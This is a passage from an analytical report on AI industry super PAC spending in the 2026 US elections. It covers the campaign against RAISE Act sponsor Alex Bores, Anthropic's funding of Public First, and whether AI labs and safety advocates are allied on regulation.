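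A group can be independent of OpenAI and still help one of its rivals, as Encode's brief helped Musk. A search for payments and messages can't reveal that kind of help, and OpenAI did not need a subpoena to find it because the brief was public.

OpenAI's requests to Encode named Musk and Meta but not Anthropic, the lab that critics most often describe as the advocates' ally. Only the request for a full list of donors could have revealed money from Anthropic or its shareholders. Even if Encode's answers about Musk are completely true, they don't rule out such funding.

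## What have industry-funded super PACs done to sponsors of state AI safety bills?

In August 2025, investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI regulation. Its first target was the sponsor of New York's AI safety bill, who was running for Congress, and it spent about $8.2 million against him. He lost by about four points to a co-sponsor of the same bill. There is no public record of a comparable attack on any other sponsor of a state AI safety bill, and the super PAC spent most of its money on candidates who were likely to win anyway.

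### Leading the Future and its donors

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. By July 2026, it and its affiliates had reported raising $75.8 million, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*. About two-thirds of this, $50 million, came from a16z and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Federal Election Commission (FEC) records cited in Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Almost all the rest came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting* reports that they gave $12.5 million each in 2025.

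HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter that draws on reporting by The Intercept and NOTUS, names several smaller donors. They include Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data-analysis company Palantir; Ron Conway, a Silicon Valley investor who usually gives to Democrats; and the AI search company Perplexity.

The group claimed to have raised $125 million in 2025, but Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found $50.8 million in that year's filings. NDTV Profit reports that the group also announced $140 million in commitments. Part of the gap may be unpaid pledges or money for the network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors.

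The main committee funds two other super PACs, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. The founders copied this design from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and hired a former Fairshake spokesman, Josh Vlasto, to run the group with Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist. Fairshake built up a very large fund, punished candidates who opposed the industry's preferred rules, and supported possible allies in both parties. Its advertisements hid those aims, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns for stricter regulation of technology companies. Such a fund may need to attack only a few candidates, because other politicians take each attack as a warning.

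Leading the Future denies that it opposes regulation. It wants one national framework instead of a "patchwork" of state laws, and it opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the group endorsed three Democrats who had called for AI regulation. It mainly objects to states acting before Congress does, which brings it into conflict with the sponsor of almost any state AI safety bill.

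Some of its spending is hard to trace. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, an ethics group, complained to the FEC that Think Big and American Mission had each sent more than 90 per cent of their spending to two Delaware corporations. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026), the complaint alleged that this concealed which companies made the advertisements. The complaint was not about who the super PACs' donors were.

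### Meta's super PACs

Meta funds its own super PACs with company money. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an anonymous tracker built from public filings, lists four. American Tech Excellence had $45 million and META California had $20 million, but both were dormant in June 2026. The other two, Forge the Future in Texas and Making Our Tomorrow in Illinois, had spent about $1.9 million on state races.

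The tracker doesn't describe any of this spending as an attack on the sponsor of a safety bill. If Meta paid for such an attack, it would be clearer evidence of conflict with a lab than anything Leading the Future has done, because the company itself would have made the decision. The $65 million Meta had not spent may have made some legislators more cautious, but nobody has measured that effect.

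### New York's RAISE Act

New York Assemblymember Alex Bores, a former computer engineer, and State Senator Andrew Gounardes proposed the RAISE Act in 2025. That November, The Tech Oversight Project described the bill as covering models that needed more than $100 million worth of computing power to train. Their developers would have to publish safety plans, share them with the state's homeland security division, and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

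The bill defined a critical harm as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and would have required developers to withhold a model that posed such a risk. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Encode, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. Its $100 million threshold and 72-hour deadline matched those in SB 1047, so it also exempted start-ups with cheaper models.

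Industry lobbyists won changes that weakened the bill before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. According to Newsday (2026), the law requires major AI companies to file reports on their safeguards against catastrophic risks that could injure more than 50 people.

Leading the Future opposed the original RAISE Act but "acceded" to the modified version, according to Newsday. It continued to campaign against Bores, whose views it called extreme. If it had wanted only to change the act, it could have stopped once Hochul signed a version it could accept. It may have feared what Bores would propose in Congress, or wanted to deter other legislators from sponsoring such bills. Either motive is compatible with accepting the law, so the campaign against Bores is weaker evidence about what the donors thought of the RAISE Act than a campaign to defeat the act would have been.

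### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores was running for the US House of Representatives in New York's 12th district, a wealthy part of Manhattan whose congressman, Jerry Nadler, was retiring. The district is heavily Democratic, so the winner of the Democratic primary was almost certain to win the seat. News that Leading the Future would target Bores came out on 17 November 2025, about a month before Hochul signed the act.

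An early advertisement argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026). The second alleged that in his former job at Palantir, Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars from technology that helped ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, deport people. His campaign wrote to Think Big that these statements were "false and defamatory", according to a City & State article reproduced by Longterm Wiki. Bores says he left Palantir because of concerns about its immigration work.

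The second advertisement, about immigration enforcement, was an odd choice for Leading the Future because Lonsdale, one of its funders, co-founded Palantir. But the subject was more likely than state AI law to turn Manhattan Democrats against a candidate. The choice fits Fairshake's method and suggests that Leading the Future cared more about defeating Bores than about persuading voters that his bill was bad.

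Bores told voters that technology billionaires wanted to make an example of him, and other wealthy donors supported him. Nguyen's *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election* describes several super PACs that backed him. Jobs and Democracy PAC belonged to Public First, a pro-regulation network partly funded by Anthropic. Dream NYC began with a large donation from a single Anthropic employee. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, set up You Can Push Back. He told Newsday he got involved because of "OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates" who wanted regulation.

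Bores's opponents used this support against him. Jack Schlossberg, a Kennedy family member who was also running, told him that he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Bores answered that the fight was between ideologies, not companies. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount to Tank This NY Democrat* quotes a statement from Leading the Future saying that Anthropic and its allies started the spending. But Leading the Future had announced its attack on Bores before these groups advertised for him.

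### How much each side spent

The amount spent against Bores is well documented, because super PACs must report such spending to the FEC within 48 hours, or 24 hours close to an election. Think Big had spent $1.2 million against him by mid-February 2026, according to the FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), and $6.5 million by 9 June, according to a later FEC report. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), which compiles the filings, gives a final figure of $8.16 million.

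Published totals for the spending in his favour range much more widely. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* gives about $13 million, for example, while Leading the Future claims $21 million. Some of the figures count one committee and others count several, and they stop at different dates. The lowest comes from an FEC (2026) filing made two weeks before the vote:

| Spending for Bores | What the figure covers | Source |
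|---|---|---|
| $3.9 million | Jobs and Democracy PAC, to 9 June | FEC |
| $10.8 million | Jobs and Democracy PAC, to 22 June | *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* |
| About $13 million | Public First's network | NOTUS, HR NEWS |
| $15 million | Public First's network | NDTV Profit |
| $19.4 million | All the pro-Bores super PACs with money from wealthy tech donors | Nguyen |
| $21 million | Five super PACs, by Leading the Future's count | The New Republic |

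Jobs and Democracy PAC therefore spent more in the last two weeks than in the rest of the campaign. For Public First's network as a whole, $13 million fits the filings better than $15 million. By July the network had reported spending $15.6 million on all the Democrats it supported, according to Citation Needed. That included more than $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee, a congresswoman from North Carolina, and smaller sums for candidates in Texas, Ohio and Pennsylvania. The $15 million figure may include costs that super PACs do not report as election spending.

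Larsen's group and Dream NYC account for most of the difference between $13 million and $19.4 million. In early June, before the heaviest spending, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* showed $1.9 million from Larsen's group and about $580,000 from Dream NYC. Guardrails Alliance, backed by unions and tech workers, joined late and spent $285,000 on advertisements for Bores, according to Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures* (2026).

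By any of the later counts, Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future, by about 1.6 to one for Public First's network alone and 2.4 to one for all the groups together. A third large spender, a super PAC backed by the city's former mayor Michael Bloomberg, had little to do with AI. It spent $10 million to help Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly.

### Lasher's victory and what it meant

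Lasher won the primary on 23 June 2026. With 85 per cent of the vote counted, he had 39.1 per cent to Bores's 35 per cent, and Schlossberg was a distant third. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war in a Manhattan congressional race* that Lasher told "the two big AI companies" in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either of them.

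On one reading, Leading the Future won, since it set out to keep Bores out of Congress and he lost. Adam Kovacevich, who founded the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly "a signal to other politicians". A legislator who writes an AI law without consulting the industry can expect to become a target. This matches Bores's account. It would also make Lasher's views on AI almost irrelevant, because Lasher had put his name to the bill but Bores had led it and become its public face.

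The other reading is that the attack backfired. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and argued that the backlash brought Bores "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Calvin supported the RAISE Act, so he had a reason to minimise the defeat. But Liz Smith, a Democratic strategist, also told Nguyen that few people had known Bores before the AI companies attacked him. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, had said before the vote that "we win either way" because Lasher was good on AI too.

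The result can't show how many votes Bores lost because of the advertisements. An Emerson College poll in May had put him level with Lasher, who had money from Bloomberg and endorsements from Bloomberg, Hochul and Nadler. Without the attack, Bores might still have lost, and he might not even have come close, because it also brought him publicity and millions of dollars in support. Leading the Future failed to replace a supporter of AI safety laws with an opponent of them. If it also wanted to frighten other legislators, what happened to them is a better test of whether it succeeded.

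### Were other sponsors attacked?

Bores is the only candidate Think Big reported spending against, according to Transformer's record of its filings up to 1 December 2026. Citation Needed's figures up to July show the whole network had spent nothing against any Republican.

Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, also won a congressional seat in San Francisco in 2026. Think Big reported no spending for or against him, though he would have been an obvious target if Leading the Future had wanted to punish every sponsor of a state AI safety bill. Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, won a House seat, and Think Big did not oppose him. Public First supported both men.

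In Utah, the White House pressured Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, to drop an AI transparency bill. He attacked the influence of AI super PACs in his campaign for the state senate and won. Axios doesn't report any spending against him by Leading the Future.

Super PAC activity is harder to check in state races than in federal ones. In May 2026 Leading the Future endorsed 16 Republican state legislators in eight states, including Utah. It supported them through advertisements by Build American AI, which did not disclose the cost. Leading the Future could run critical advertisements about other state legislators in the same way, and these would not appear in the FEC data.

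The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than advocates sometimes make. Leading the Future spent heavily against one sponsor, Bores, and publicised the attack, but it did not go on to attack sponsors in general. The attack may have been enough of a warning, or the reaction to it may have discouraged the group from trying again. A count of attacks would also miss any legislators who were too afraid to introduce a bill.

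### The group's record in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterm elections. It backed 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 of them (85 per cent) had won when NDTV Profit counted, with two races still undecided. That success rate is less impressive than it sounds because many of these candidates were in safe seats and had no notable record on AI.

The Leading the Future network did worse in close races. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that most of its candidates in competitive races lost, including the Republicans Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana. Among the losing candidates, the network spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. NDTV Profit puts that spending at more than $4.1 million. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler,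 2026) attributes $4.8 million to Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future.

The candidates the group backed did not always share its policy positions. The group spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI regulations that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the main recipients of its support, called for federal guardrails. Goodwill among members of Congress could still help the donors without the group having to unseat the sponsors of state laws, because it is much easier to block or weaken a bill than to pass one.

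### How much of this was a fight with the labs?

OpenAI says that Leading the Future does not act for it. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, the company wrote that it had given nothing to any super PAC and that the Brockmans had donated in a personal capacity. It added that it did not direct the group or have "visibility into their operations", and that "no outside political group" represented its views. It also criticised astroturfing, the practice of making a paid campaign look like a grassroots movement.

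Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* challenges this account. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had advised on setting up the group. People in AI policy circles believed he had also picked Vlasto to help run it, and neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked. OpenAI said Lehane was consulted at the start but was no longer involved. Lehane told reporters he disliked some of the group's tactics.

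Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer in May that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt with Moffatt and Vlasto, not with him. Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI. Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. Even so, his remark suggests that people inside the network distinguished between Brockman and OpenAI less carefully than the company did.

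Brockman also made the separation harder to maintain. He told WIRED that his political donations served OpenAI's mission, which he called "bigger than companies", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*.

Days after OpenAI criticised astroturfing, Build American AI admitted that an outside contractor had run anonymous accounts on X. The journalist Taylor Lorenz and The Midas Project, one of the groups OpenAI had subpoenaed, had exposed the accounts. At about the same time, the network's position on state laws moved closer to OpenAI's. OpenAI endorsed an Illinois safety bill, and Build American AI then endorsed it too, with reservations about the bill's audits. Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions against its sponsor. An a16z-backed group had opposed both measures. The shift could reflect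 OpenAI's influence, or the network may have decided that opposing popular laws was a mistake.

Many of OpenAI's employees disagreed with their president. In May, some of them pressed Lehane about the company's links to Leading the Future. By early June, OpenAI staff had made 21 donations to Bores, worth $57,500, according to Transformer's tracker. Anthropic's staff had given him $186,000. Sneha Revanur, Encode's founder, said the donations suggested that OpenAI's employees felt able to "criticize and even flatly oppose" their leaders (quoted in Center for Political Accountability, 2026).

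Some of the company's former critics also donated. Todor Markov, who had joined the court brief against OpenAI's restructuring, gave $50,000 to Jobs and Democracy PAC, and Steven Adler gave $10,000. Transformer lists Markov's employer as Meta's AI laboratory, which shows that an employee's donation is weak evidence of his employer's policy.

Brockman had promised Leading the Future a further $25 million in 2026, but The New York Times reported in September that he and his wife had backed out. According to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*, he wrote in an internal message that the group "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction for its staff, and that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time". Employees had warned that the donations could drive colleagues to Anthropic, according to leaked messages published by Semafor and relayed by the Emirati newspaper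 Emarat Al Youm (2026). Conway distanced himself from the group in October and said through a spokesperson that he would not donate again.

The withdrawal suggests that the conflict was hurting OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic for researchers. But Brockman gave disruption within the company as his reason, not a change of mind about regulation, and he did not ask for the first $25 million back.

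Most of the disclosed money came from a16z, whose opposition is weak evidence of what the labs want, as was its campaign against SB 1047. Brockman's donation is better evidence, because he helps run a frontier lab and $25 million is far more than an executive needs to spend to look independent of safety advocates. The donation counts against a working partnership between the advocates and OpenAI's leadership, but less strongly than the subpoenas do, because OpenAI issued those itself.

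The race is weaker evidence against parallel support, the view that labs and advocates want the same laws. Leading the Future accepted the RAISE Act in its final form, so its donors may have tolerated the law while they punished the man who proposed it. But the law applies to major AI companies and places no special burden on newcomers, so it would be a poor way to keep them out.

In the fight over Bores, OpenAI's president and a16z were on one side and money linked to Anthropic was on the other, so the fight is not evidence against an alliance between advocates and only Anthropic. Kovacevich argued that Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. Without that support, he said, "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily".

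## Does Anthropic's political money restore the alliance claim?

Anthropic's donations restore part of the alliance claim. In 2026 the company gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, so at least one lab and one group of advocates have knowingly cooperated. That is closer cooperation than in Yandle's example of Sunday closing laws, where the bootleggers and Baptists never had to meet. But the donations link only one lab to one political network, and nobody has shown that Anthropic profits from the rules the network promotes.

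### Public First and its founders

Former congressmen Brad Carson (Democrat, Oklahoma) and Chris Stewart (Republican, Utah) launched the network in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future. In *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, Eth quotes Carson on his aim of guarding against risks to "our children, jobs, national security, and humanity".

Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), a type of US nonprofit that can campaign on public issues and do some election work without naming its donors. It funds three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and Public First raises money for the other two. The network also has ties to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group that Leicht, in *The Flood*, calls the leading safety advocacy group connected to Public First.

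Anthropic's staff were interested in the project from the start. The Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* cites a November 2025 New York Times report that senior employees were discussing how the company could spend money on politics, and that its executives would probably donate to Carson's network. Carson told the Examiner that he had talked to donors inside and outside the industry, and he would not promise to refuse Anthropic's money.

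### Did half the money come from Anthropic?

According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), the group announced that total on 30 June, when Anthropic had given $20 million, or a quarter. On 21 July Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million. If the June total was right, the second gift brought it to at least $100 million and Anthropic's share to no more than 40 per cent. Scripps News reported in September 2026 that the group had raised $80 million and that half of it came from Anthropic, but those two figures seem to date from different months. Outsiders can't verify the group's total because the nonprofit does not have to publish a list of donors.

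Anthropic also restricted how the group could use the money, saying in its July announcement that neither gift could be used to influence an election for federal, state or local office. The company had not mentioned this restriction in February, and for about two months news outlets assumed that its money would pay for election advertising. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that the company disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked about the federal ban on political contributions by government contractors. The Defense Department had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Transformer thought the silence had probably helped Public First by making the network look like a credible match for Leading the Future.

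If Public First Action has respected the restriction, other donors must have paid for its election work. The super PACs' filings, as compiled in Transformer's tracker and in Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026), show where their money came from up to 30 September 2026:

| Super PAC | Total raised | From Public First Action | From named Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | $4.9 million | $1.0 million | $3.2 million |
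| Jobs and Democracy PAC | $20.7 million | $15.4 million | $0.1 million |
| Defending Our Values | $8.4 million | $7.9 million | $0.1 million |

The Public First super PAC passed about $4.4 million to the other two, so adding the three totals would count that money twice. Excluding those transfers, the three raised about $29.7 million. About 82 per cent of that came from Public First Action and 11 per cent from Anthropic staff, including $1 million from Dario Amodei.

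Much of the staff money arrived just before the primary in which the network was backing Alex Bores. Four employees gave a total of $2.15 million between 8 and 11 June, according to the donor list in Citation Needed's *Public First*. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that in the same quarter the Public First super PAC sent $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which was advertising for Bores.

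Citation Needed describes the network as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic. The filings neither show this nor rule it out. Public First Action gave the super PACs about $24 million with no named source, and Anthropic's founders or employees could have supplied some of it as private citizens. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticised this arrangement when the sum was $5.5 million. It pointed out that Public First Action lists transparency among its main demands of AI companies, and that Leading the Future's super PAC names its donors.

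The restriction on Anthropic's gifts also matters less than it appears to. A 501(c)(4) may not make election work its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that election work must be less than half of its spending. Each Anthropic dollar that the group spends on public education therefore lets it spend almost a dollar from other donors on elections. Educational ads can also closely resemble campaign ads. In one, Public First Action said that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to urge him to support AI safeguards, but did not tell them how to vote.

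### The network's results in 2026

Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, according to NDTV Profit. By 1 December, its super PACs had reported spending only about $26.4 million for or against candidates. The rest may be issue advertising and other work by the nonprofit. If so, the $63 million probably includes some of the money that Anthropic says cannot be used in elections.

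Ten of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. The winners included Scott Wiener, who had followed SB 1047 with SB 53, and Manny Rutinel. Politico's Miller and colleagues report that Rutinel made his work on state AI laws central to his campaign.

Neither man seems to owe his seat to Public First. Citation Needed's figures show that by July neither was among the eight candidates on whom its super PACs had spent the most. The smallest of those eight totals was about $740,000. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that AI groups had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races by late October. Wiener and Rutinel had also written their best-known AI bills before Public First's network existed. Their victories show that a candidate can sponsor such bills and still win, which is useful to advocates, but they are little evidence of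 what Anthropic's money bought.

Anthropic's employees also donated directly to candidates, who can decide how to use the money. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 of these donations, worth more than $880,000, by the end of March 2026, compared with 162 worth more than $300,000 from OpenAI's employees. Bores and Wiener were among the recipients. Anthropic said its employees made these donations as private citizens.

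### Anthropic's stated reasons

When it announced the first gift, Anthropic (2026) wrote that there were few organised efforts to mobilise people who understood the risks of AI, while "vast resources" had gone to their opponents. It wanted transparency from developers of the most powerful models, a strong federal framework, export controls on AI chips, and targeted rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. It argued that these policies were not for its own benefit, because they would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It also denied wanting to hold back smaller developers and said that transparency rules should exempt them.

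By July the company was arguing that transparency alone was insufficient, and that governments should be able to verify safety claims, fine companies, and slow or block the release of a model that poses a serious risk of catastrophe. It also wanted to stop "distillation attacks", in which a developer copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

### The case for a single-firm alliance

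Anthropic already tests its models for dangerous abilities and publishes safety policies, so a law that requires this would add little to its costs. A rival that does less would have to hire people, change its procedures and perhaps delay its releases. Anthropic could then win some of the rival's customers. It would look selfish if it were the only one asking for such a law, but it can pay a nonprofit run by two former members of Congress to ask on behalf of children, workers and national security. This would be Smith and Yandle's cooperative form, in which the bootlegger funds the Baptist.

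Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts Anthropic's value at close to $1 trillion. The $40 million in donations would therefore pay for itself if it raised the company's value by about 0.004 per cent. The donations are also a weak sign of sincerity, because a company of that size can afford to be generous.

Some of Anthropic's policy proposals would help the company more directly than a transparency law would. Export controls and action against distillation would hold back Chinese developers without imposing any duty on Anthropic. A government power to block dangerous models would resemble the licensing that Altman proposed in 2023. According to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*, some competitors object that Anthropic's proposals would slow American development and help China.

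The advocates could also come to depend on Anthropic without taking instructions from it. Leicht expects many employees of the leading labs to become very rich when their companies go public, and some of them to spend the money on AI safety politics. An Anthropic employee's fortune depends on how well Anthropic does, so groups that relied on donations from its employees would have a financial reason to avoid harming the company, even if each donor sincerely wanted strict rules.

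### Does Anthropic gain from the rules?

Anthropic correctly replies that the laws would bind it too, but a rule can bind a company and still help it by hurting its rivals more. Altria supported federal regulation of cigarettes when it already had half the market. The argument for a single-firm alliance therefore depends on whether the laws would burden Anthropic less than its rivals.

That difference is probably small for the laws that states have passed so far. The safety plans and incident reports that California and New York require are a trivial expense for OpenAI, Google and Meta, and start-ups with cheaper models are exempt.

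A power to block releases could matter more, since a lab might lose customers after even a few weeks' delay. But Anthropic might be the first company to suffer from such a power. Its Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic considered the model dangerous enough to limit access to selected organisations that could fix the flaws. A regulator might have imposed the same limits, or stricter ones.

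Anthropic would still benefit if its rivals had to be equally careful, because a lab that holds back a dangerous model loses business to any lab that does not. A company that cared only about safety would want a rule that bound its competitors, and so would a company that wanted to recover the sales it lost by being cautious. Anthropic's support for such a rule therefore doesn't show whether it is motivated by safety or by sales.

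The other donors are better evidence about the advocates than about Anthropic. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave $500,000 to the Public First super PAC. He told Transformer he wanted to counteract the industry's political spending and that Leading the Future had motivated him "in particular". An employee of Google DeepMind gave $250,000 to a network that wants stricter rules for her employer. These donors make it harder to call the campaign a front for Anthropic. But Yandle's model includes sincere supporters, and their sincerity does not explain why the company joined them.

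Americans for Responsible Innovation also rejected a draft bill that a front for Anthropic might have welcomed. Leicht says the bill, by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would have made the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI national and easier to enforce, in return for overriding many state AI laws. The group ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht, who liked the draft, thinks its opponents expected to get a better bill later. These opponents had also allied with child safety groups, labour unions and populists who would never have accepted the trade.

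His explanation concerns the advocates' tactics and coalition. However, Anthropic had said in February that it opposed overriding state laws unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards, so the rejection may have suited the company too. A clause that Anthropic requested and that was expensive for everyone else would be much better evidence of a bootlegger's motive. So would an internal Anthropic estimate of what a bill would cost its rivals.

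### Advocates who oppose Anthropic

Some safety advocates distrust Anthropic, and a few want it to stop altogether. Some object to its lobbying on state bills. Anthropic helped weaken SB 1047 in 2024, and its policy head, Jack Clark, criticised New York's RAISE Act in 2025. A year later, the network Anthropic funded backed the act's author. Advocates also accused the company of opposing nearly every rule that went beyond transparency. Its July 2026 proposals partly address that complaint, though calling for stronger laws in general is easier than endorsing a particular bill.

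In February 2026, the month of its first gift to Public First Action, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This was a serious retreat for anyone who had seen the pledge as the main difference between Anthropic and other labs. It also gives Anthropic a reason to want legislation, since a law could make its competitors pause as well.

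Activists who want AI companies to stop building more powerful systems have treated Anthropic as an opponent. In September 2025 one of them, Guido Reichstadter, went on hunger strike outside its San Francisco office. A year later an Anthropic researcher resigned and wrote that his colleagues believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, Democrats responded by loudly demanding new regulation. People who believe AI could kill everyone that soon are unlikely to be satisfied with a law that requires Anthropic to publish its safety plans.

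These disputes are weak evidence against an alliance between Anthropic and the advocates it funds, because the activists and the recipients of its money are mostly different people. The disputes have also done Anthropic far less harm than the campaign against OpenAI's restructuring threatened to do to OpenAI. The evidence against the single-firm claim would be stronger if Public First Action itself tried to defeat something Anthropic badly wanted.

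Groups outside the network have taken various positions on its money:

- **Guardrails Alliance**, which also supported Bores, campaigns against what it considers attempts by AI billionaires to buy elections.
- **Demand Progress Action**, a progressive campaign group, has an AI adviser, Colin McGlynn, who told The New Republic that he would rather none of these political committees existed. Since they do, he prefers that some of the money support regulation.
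- **Public Citizen**, the consumer group that criticised OpenAI's restructuring, has a lobbyist, Craig Holman, who warned through the Washington Examiner that government contractors use nonprofits to get around the ban on political contributions.

Encode, the Center for AI Safety and The Midas Project do not appear in Anthropic's announcements or among the super PACs' largest donors. A company's gift to an advocacy group would not necessarily show up in either place, so their absence does not prove that they have taken no money from Anthropic, but a claim that Anthropic funds them needs other evidence. Encode and Anthropic both supported SB 53, but each could have done so separately, without any payment.

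### A divided industry

Campaign Legal Center adds together more than $180 million in political money from leading AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, their executives and their investors, and says they want to elect candidates who will advance "their preferred policies". Treating these donors as one group makes sense for its main concern, that a few rich donors can drown out everyone else, but it hides the disagreement that put them on opposite sides of the Bores race. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), OpenAI wants only federal regulation, while Anthropic also supports state laws.

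The split refutes the claim that the leading labs and the advocates form a common front for state AI safety laws. It doesn't show that the labs disagree about everything, and NDTV Profit notes that both networks enthusiastically promote AI.

The single-firm version predicts such a split, but so does the view that Anthropic sincerely wants stricter rules than its rivals do. The split is therefore not evidence about Anthropic's motives.

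Anthropic's $40 million gift to Public First Action is different, because a lab that had no alliance with advocates would be very unlikely to give that much to a group campaigning for AI safeguards. Under the definition used for a working partnership, the gift is itself cooperation, so the two are allies whatever Anthropic's motives are. Critics also charge that the alliance exists to enrich Anthropic, but they have yet to demonstrate the commercial gain this would require.

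## Do the labs oppose safety rules, or only rules they did not shape?

The labs do not oppose every safety rule. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both supported an Illinois law that was stricter than the California law OpenAI had declined to endorse a year earlier. But industry pressure weakened some rules before labs accepted them. OpenAI also still wants Congress to override state laws on frontier AI, a position prominent safety groups reject.

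Defenders of the alliance claim can use this record to make a good reply to the argument from conflict, which is that the fight over SB 1047 was a negotiation. A company attacks a draft that would cost it too much, wins changes and then endorses the result, as the cigarette companies did in 1998. The advocates accept the weaker text because it is better than no law, and the company's support helps pass it. On this view, an alliance forms once the text suits the labs, so the earlier conflict is no evidence against it.

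As with the amendments to SB 1047, the reply is most convincing if the new terms burden rivals more than the labs themselves. It can't easily explain why a lab would withhold support from a mild law and then support a stricter one.

### Lobbying over the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts heavy duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. In September 2022, while officials were negotiating the text, OpenAI sent them a seven-page paper arguing that its language model GPT-3 was not a high-risk system "by itself". Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, disclosed the lobbying a month after Altman asked the US Senate for AI licensing. According to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023), Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to loosen the rules. They wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that applied AI to a high-risk use, not on the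 often larger companies that built general-purpose systems.

That proposal would have moved costs from the biggest developers to their customers. But it would not have protected those developers from competition, because a start-up that built its own general-purpose model would also have avoided the duties.

The companies had some success. A later draft of the Act dropped wording that described general-purpose systems as high-risk, according to the International Business Times. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, said OpenAI "got what they asked for". In *Byte by byte* (2023), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, described a further push to limit the rules for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which many applications run.

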